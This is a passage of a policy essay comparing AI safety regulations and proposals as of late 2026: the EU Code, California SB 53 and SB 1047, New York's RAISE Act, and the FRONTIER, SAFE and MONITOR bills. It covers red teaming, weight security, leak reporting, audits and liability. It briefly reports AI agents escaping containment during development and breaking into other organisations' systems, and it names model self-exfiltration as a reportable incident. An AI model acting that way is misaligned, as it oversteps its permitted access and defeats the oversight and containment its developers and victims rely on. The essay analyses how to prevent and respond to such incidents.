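An executive order from the same month offers developers a voluntary government review of a model up to 30 days before its release. If the reviewers get the model at the start of that period, they have about as long as the 20 business days in the EU's Code. The government has not published the framework for these reviews, so outsiders can't tell what the reviewers look for or what happens if they find a problem. The order also leaves out open-weight models, which seem to need review before release more than other models do, since nobody can take back published weights.

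On 29 September companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump. The White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

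How useful the accord is will depend largely on those standards, which could cover the protection of weights and plans for a leak, or little more than paperwork. Outside auditors would be better than the company checking itself, but an audit can't replace red teaming. An auditor mainly checks whether a company follows its procedures, and a company can follow them perfectly and still release a model that is easy to jailbreak.

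The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is broader but vaguer. Six countries and ten companies signed it on 9 November, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). If an intruder breaks into one developer's systems, a shared alert could still help other developers check for the same intruder.

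### The same theft under different rules

In the invented theft described earlier, a developer discovers early on a Saturday that someone is copying its weights, and the model appears on a public forum on Wednesday. The EU's Code would give the developer until Thursday to tell the AI Office, so even a report made on time could come too late to help. New York's 72-hour deadline would fall earlier, on Tuesday, if the final law covers a theft that injures no one.

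In California, the developer would not have to report the theft at first. If criminals used the model against a hospital a month later and a patient was injured as a result, the developer would have to report this within 15 days of discovering it. None of these rules requires the developer to phone the makers of the vulnerable software, though that would probably do the most good.

| Rules | Must the developer red-team? | Must it secure the weights? | Must it plan for or report a leak or escape? | Position in early December 2026 |
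|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes | Yes, to an "adequate" level | Must report serious incidents without undue delay | In force; requests for information but no fines |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, usually with outside evaluators | Yes, at least against insiders and professional gangs; exempt if weaker than an open-weight model | Must report theft or self-exfiltration within five days; limited planning duties | Voluntary; Meta has not signed |
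| California SB 53 | Must describe its testing and follow the description | Must describe its security and follow the description | Must describe its response; must report within 15 days, but a theft counts only if someone is killed or injured | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Must publish and follow a safety plan | As part of the safety plan | Must report safety incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
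| US executive order of June 2026 | No; offers a voluntary review of closed models | No | No | Framework unpublished |
| White House Accord | No; promises outside auditors | Depends on standards due by 31 January 2027 | Depends on the same standards | Voluntary; auditors due by 31 December 2026 |
| Paris Call | Promises outside testing "where appropriate" | No specific standard | Promises shared alerts, with no deadline | Voluntary; the US, China, Google and Meta have not signed |

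## How much further could regulation go, and would it work?

Most of the rules now in force let developers set their own standards. California nearly went further in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) describes the bill's June 2024 version, which covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and over $100 million of computing to train. Before training began, the developer would have needed protections against unauthorised access and the ability to shut down every copy it controlled. It would have had to report a theft or escape of the weights within 72 hours. From 2028 it would also have needed a certificate from an accredited outside auditor before using or releasing a model. The fine for a first violation could have reached 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour. For a model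 that cost $500 million on that measure, the maximum would have been $50 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it singled out large, expensive models whether or not anyone used them for risky work, and said that smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He feared the bill would give the public a false sense of security. In a passage that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted, he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted rules based on an empirical study of where AI was heading.

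State lawmakers became more cautious after the veto. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the bills they proposed the next year dropped liability for developers and focused on transparency. A July 2025 draft of SB 53, for example, would have required developers only to disclose whether they could shut a model down.

Newsom now supports most of what he rejected in 2024. On 18 November 2026 he released recommendations for the state to set baseline safety standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Companies would need verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. None of this is law yet. Newsom's demand for evidence was reasonable in 2024, but it is a much weaker reason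 to wait now that agents from three companies have broken into other organisations' systems.

California and Congress are now considering five main measures, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest: disclosure, binding security standards, outside audits, approval before release, and liability for harm. Liability is hard to rank.

### Disclosure, and the promises of 2023

A disclosure law makes developers publish their safety plans and report incidents. The main federal proposal of this kind is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026. As introduced, the bill would require large developers to publish how they protect weights and respond to incidents, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). They would also have to report any unauthorised access to weights, even if no one was hurt. That would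 close the worst gap in SB 53, because the government would learn of a theft while there was still time to warn people.

In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and many other groups argued that transparency will keep falling short unless Congress adds binding standards. Publishing a plan does not ensure that it is a good one. The best study of earlier promises partly supports the groups' argument.

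In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to protect unreleased model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the companies on 30 yes-or-no questions. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%. On weight security, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

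Three of the questions were about whether a company had shown that it protected its model weights with cybersecurity, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on who could access them. The 16 companies could have earned 48 points in total on these questions, so a score of 17% means that they earned eight, all of which went to Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The score measures what companies had published by the end of 2024, which may differ from what they were doing. They had never promised to publish their security measures and had good reasons to keep some of them secret. Several of the companies that scored zero hardly develop models at all. So the study shows only that the public could not tell whether 11 companies were protecting their weights, a year or more after most of them had promised to do so.

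Since then, the EU and California have started requiring leading developers to describe their security, so the same companies would probably score better today. But better disclosure may not mean better protection. OpenAI had the highest overall score, yet two years later its security was reportedly still at or just below SL3. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments set a precise goal, specify what evidence would show that a company had met it, and let the public check. The White House Accord of September 2026 at least has deadlines and outside auditors, which the 2023 commitments lacked.

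Disclosure is still worth having. It takes little effort, and stronger measures depend on it because a regulator can't investigate a theft it doesn't know about.

### Binding security standards

A binding standard sets how well developers must protect a model and lets the government punish those that fall short. Newsom's recommendations include one, and so does the SAFE AI Act, a federal bill that Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined in November. The bill would create safety requirements and civil penalties for breaking them, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

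The obvious starting point for a standard on protecting weights is RAND's SL3, which already comes as a list of controls that an auditor can check. The standard could also set minimum conditions for red teaming, such as testing with the safeguards off. To prepare for leaks, it could require a register of all copies of the weights, a list of people to warn, and staff on every shift who are allowed to disconnect a server.

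Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes private verification of AI, objects that detailed, fixed rules won't work because the technology changes faster than any law. This is a serious problem for standards that list specific measures. For example, a rule written in 2024 might have limited the amount of outgoing data without considering how far a thief could compress the weights before sending them out.

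Lawmakers can avoid much of this problem by writing the goal into law and letting a regulator choose the measures. The EU's Code already does this in part by describing the attackers a developer must be able to stop. That goal stays useful as attackers' tools improve, but someone has to keep testing whether the company meets it.

The effect of shutdown rules depends heavily on their definitions. In July, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to keep the ability to stop their systems, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But the bill covers only systems offered to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The break-in at Hugging Face, which prompted the bill, began in a test and involved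 an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

### Outside audits

An audit law would give outsiders a right to inspect what developers now show them by choice. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require large developers to have a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety plan. The very largest, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development, would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the plan is good enough. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

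A company can pass a compliance audit by following a weak plan, whereas the licensed verifier would have to judge whether the red team tried hard enough or whether a gang could steal the weights.

California has started to build a market for independent AI auditing. Governor Newsom recently signed two laws, one that sets up a framework for independent verification organisations and one that creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

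NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected that an earlier draft of the federal bill could put developers' trade secrets and private records at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. An auditor who knows how several companies guard their weights would be an attractive target for spies. Auditors would reduce this risk by inspecting on the developer's premises and taking no detailed records away.

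A more fundamental objection is that nobody knows how to do some of these audits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's proposals for federal law, points out that private assessors would have to start from scratch. Gekker and colleagues list protocols for auditing AI companies among the most important work still to be done. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* accepts that adequate tests don't exist and argues that this is the reason to license several competing verifiers, who can improve their methods as models change.

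Competition could also lower standards if developers choose their own verifier and prefer a lenient one. The July bill would let the government revoke licences and have Congress's auditors report each year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry. A simpler protection would be for the regulator to choose the verifier and the developer to pay.

The objection that methods are too immature applies more to red teaming than to the other two practices, because nobody can yet say how much red teaming is enough to call a model safe. To check weight security, auditors can hire skilled attackers to try to copy a dummy file. To check a leak plan, they can run a timed exercise. Lawmakers could require those two audits now and allow more time for tests of the models themselves to mature.

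Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who previously worked on responsible AI at Meta, warns that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". In Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), she asks what happens when an evaluator finds a problem. The July bill provides a response only if the danger is imminent. Fathom, which otherwise praised the bill, wanted the government to be able to make companies fix gaps earlier. That seems right, especially for weights, because by the time a theft looks imminent it may be too late to build better defences.

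### Approval before release

Under an approval law, a developer could not release a model until someone outside the company agreed. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would set up such a licensing system. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare these two bills with the revised FRONTIER Act and judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest.

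| Proposal | Who would examine the model | When the government could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (June 2024 version, vetoed after amendment) | The developer; accredited auditors from 2028 | Through a court, after harm or an imminent threat to public safety |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 version, since revised) | Private verifiers licensed by the government | By emergency order, if catastrophic risk is imminent |
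| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Before release, by withholding approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | Before internal or external use, if the model seems unacceptably dangerous; also by emergency order |

Of all the regulatory instruments, requiring approval before release would give red-team results the most weight. A licensing agency could have asked for more tests before OpenAI released Astra. It could also require proof of SL3 security and a rehearsed leak plan for a licence, though Hashim and colleagues report no such conditions in any of the three bills. Approval is especially valuable for open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw them after release.

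The strongest objection to requiring approval is that it lets the government delay useful products and favour some companies, perhaps for poor reasons. The White House's unpublished review framework is already a voluntary version of such approval, and a presidential order lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models the framework covers, using tests that may be classified. Adam Thierer of the think tank R Street called this a "de facto licensing regime" made behind closed doors (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). Smaller companies worry that customers will prefer "government-approved" models from the largest ones.

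Open rules, deadlines and a right of appeal would partly address this. The July FRONTIER Act includes some of these protections for its emergency orders. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and a developer could demand a hearing at which the government has to justify the order. Companies may also fare worse without formal rules. In June 2026 the government had no licensing law for AI models and used export controls against Fable 5 instead. Refusing the model a license before launch would have disrupted far fewer people.

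Approval also comes too late if it applies only to public releases. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that regulators concentrate on the terms of release and pay too little attention to how developers deploy and contain their models, where the July failure occurred. A licence to sell a model would not have stopped agents that escaped while it was still in development. SAFE is clearly better than MONITOR on this point because it includes tests before internal use.

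In autumn 2026, Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which would give the government a much narrower power. The Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model, and could do so only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). No other federal agency could suspend a model. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. Requiring a judge protects companies from arbitrary orders, but the harm threshold would make it hard to act on a model whose dangers are serious but uncertain.

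Six weeks later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published proposals that went considerably further. They included mandatory independent testing, government power to block unsafe models, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reported. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

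### Liability for harm

Liability makes a developer pay for harm its model causes. It doesn't require inspectors or a list of approved measures, since the developer has to work out how to avoid being sued. In principle, it encourages all three practices, because a company that might have to pay for crimes committed with its stolen model has a reason to find out what the model can do, guard it, and warn potential victims quickly.

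Two lawsuits from November 2026 test how far existing law goes. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. Public Citizen and other nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division on 12 November to block further development of the most advanced models. The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and on company leaders' warnings about the technology, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*.

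California's case looks easier to prove because it concerns a break-in that has already happened, with a victim, a detailed timeline and OpenAI's own account of the warnings it missed. The nonprofits are asking a court to prevent possible future harm at five companies with different safeguards. Judges may well think a legislature should decide that.

The main weakness of liability is that it relies on the threat of a payment the developer may never have to make. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of a theft that would cause $10 billion of harm. If courts always made it pay, its expected cost would be $200 million a year, and security that halved the risk would be worth up to $100 million a year to the company. If there were only a one-in-ten chance that someone would trace the harm to the stolen model and win in court, the same security would be worth only $10 million a year. A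 catastrophe could also cost more than the developer owns. Compulsory insurance would help with that, though insurers have very little data for setting premiums.

Liability may also make companies less open. OpenAI published its missed warnings voluntarily, but a company that expects a lawsuit will be tempted to write less down. Lawmakers could counter this by treating a failure to test or report as evidence of negligence, and by reducing penalties for companies that report promptly.

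The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This fits an escape like the one in July very well, but a theft less well, because a criminal who uses stolen weights to attack a hospital intends the result. A law meant to improve weight security would need to specify whether a careless developer shares responsibility for what the thief does.

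The Institute for Security and Technology thinks liability is what would give a developer's other duties real consequences, but it found that OpenAI's proposals stated liability only as a general principle. Liability can't replace standards and audits, because courts act years after a leak, so it is probably most useful as a supplement to them.

### Rivals abroad and files already online

The US government can fine an American developer, inspect its offices and stop its releases. The government has much less power over Chinese developers such as Moonshot and DeepSeek. It could restrict their American business or forbid American cloud companies to host their models, but it would need China's consent to send evaluators into their offices. No law can recall Kimi K3, though a ban on hosting it would make it harder to run, and honest users would mostly obey the ban.

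Opponents of regulation argue that strict rules would hold back American companies while foreign ones catch up. Mozilla estimated in a September report that closed American models lead open-weight ones by just over four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. A 90-day wait would use up most of that lead if rivals didn't wait too. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, quoted in the same article, thinks many of the safety concerns are genuine but notes that the companies raising them also have a commercial interest in holding off cheaper competitors.

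This objection applies mainly to rules that delay development. Rules on weight security would make it harder for foreign rivals to catch up by stealing a model. Some delay to releases may also set American developers back less than it seems, because rivals that distil their models can't start copying them until they have access. Still, only an agreement with China could make every leading developer run the same tests.

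### Thresholds and secret rules

Many of these proposals apply only above a fixed amount of computing or money. At the pace Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. A model that took 10^26 calculations to train could be matched two years later with an eighth as many, and a threshold of 10^26 would miss the new model. This supports Newsom's objection about size. The July FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its thresholds, but the sponsors' summary mentions no power to lower them. A better rule would also cover any model that matches an already regulated one on tests of dangerous abilities.

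A regulator can't publish every detail of how developers should guard weights, or which test questions reveal skill with biological weapons, but nobody can judge a standard that is entirely secret. Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote of the White House framework, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." A government could publish the standard's goal, who must meet it and whether each company passed, and keep only the test details secret.

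### Who would do the checking

The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a testing requirement is effective only to the extent that CAISI, the government's testing centre, has the staff and tools to keep up. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* makes a similar criticism of the July bill. The institute adds that because there are only about five leading developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new private industry.

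A rough calculation suggests that this is affordable. If five developers each release eight models a year and each test takes a team 20 working days, the tests would take 800 working days a year, which four full-time teams could cover. With 15 specialists per team, that is 60 people, compared with 36 in the EU's model evaluation unit. Hiring is more likely to be a problem than cost, because AI companies want the same people. Testing models during development, as SAFE would require, would take many more people.

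The timing may matter as much as the staff. Commerce could issue emergency orders under SAFE almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law, or around the end of 2028 if Congress passed it in mid-2027. Democrats take control of Congress in January with 56 of the 100 senators, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump would also have to sign. SAFE is the only one of the three bills with a Republican backer. None of the three would now override stronger state laws, so California could act first.

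### What nuclear plants have to rehearse

American nuclear power plants are an example of compulsory security and emergency planning. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines the attackers that a plant's guards must be able to defeat. It publishes a general description of these attackers but keeps the details secret, and an AI regulator could do the same for weight security. A 2005 law requires the NRC to evaluate each plant's security at least every three years with mock attacks, in which a trained team tries to reach vital equipment.

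After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC also made an adequate emergency plan a condition of operating a reactor. Operators have had to rehearse their plans with state and local authorities, normally in a full exercise every two years, and be able to alert those authorities within 15 minutes of declaring an emergency. The EU's Code gives a developer five days to report stolen weights and requires no such exercise.

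The comparison with nuclear plants fails in several places. NRC rules leave defense against attacks by foreign states to the government rather than plant operators, but states are the most capable thieves of model weights. Because a reactor stays in one place, planners know which towns to warn, whereas a leaked model can be anywhere within hours. Engineers also understand fairly well how a reactor can fail, while a developer may still be discovering what its model can do. Plants run for decades under much the same plan, but a developer may replace its best model within months.

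Testing plans under realistic conditions would transfer well to AI, because staff may be unable to carry out a leak plan they have never rehearsed. An inspector could have a trusted insider start copying a dummy file out of the company at 2 a.m. on a Saturday, then time how long staff took to notice, disconnect the server and phone the first person on the plan's contact list.
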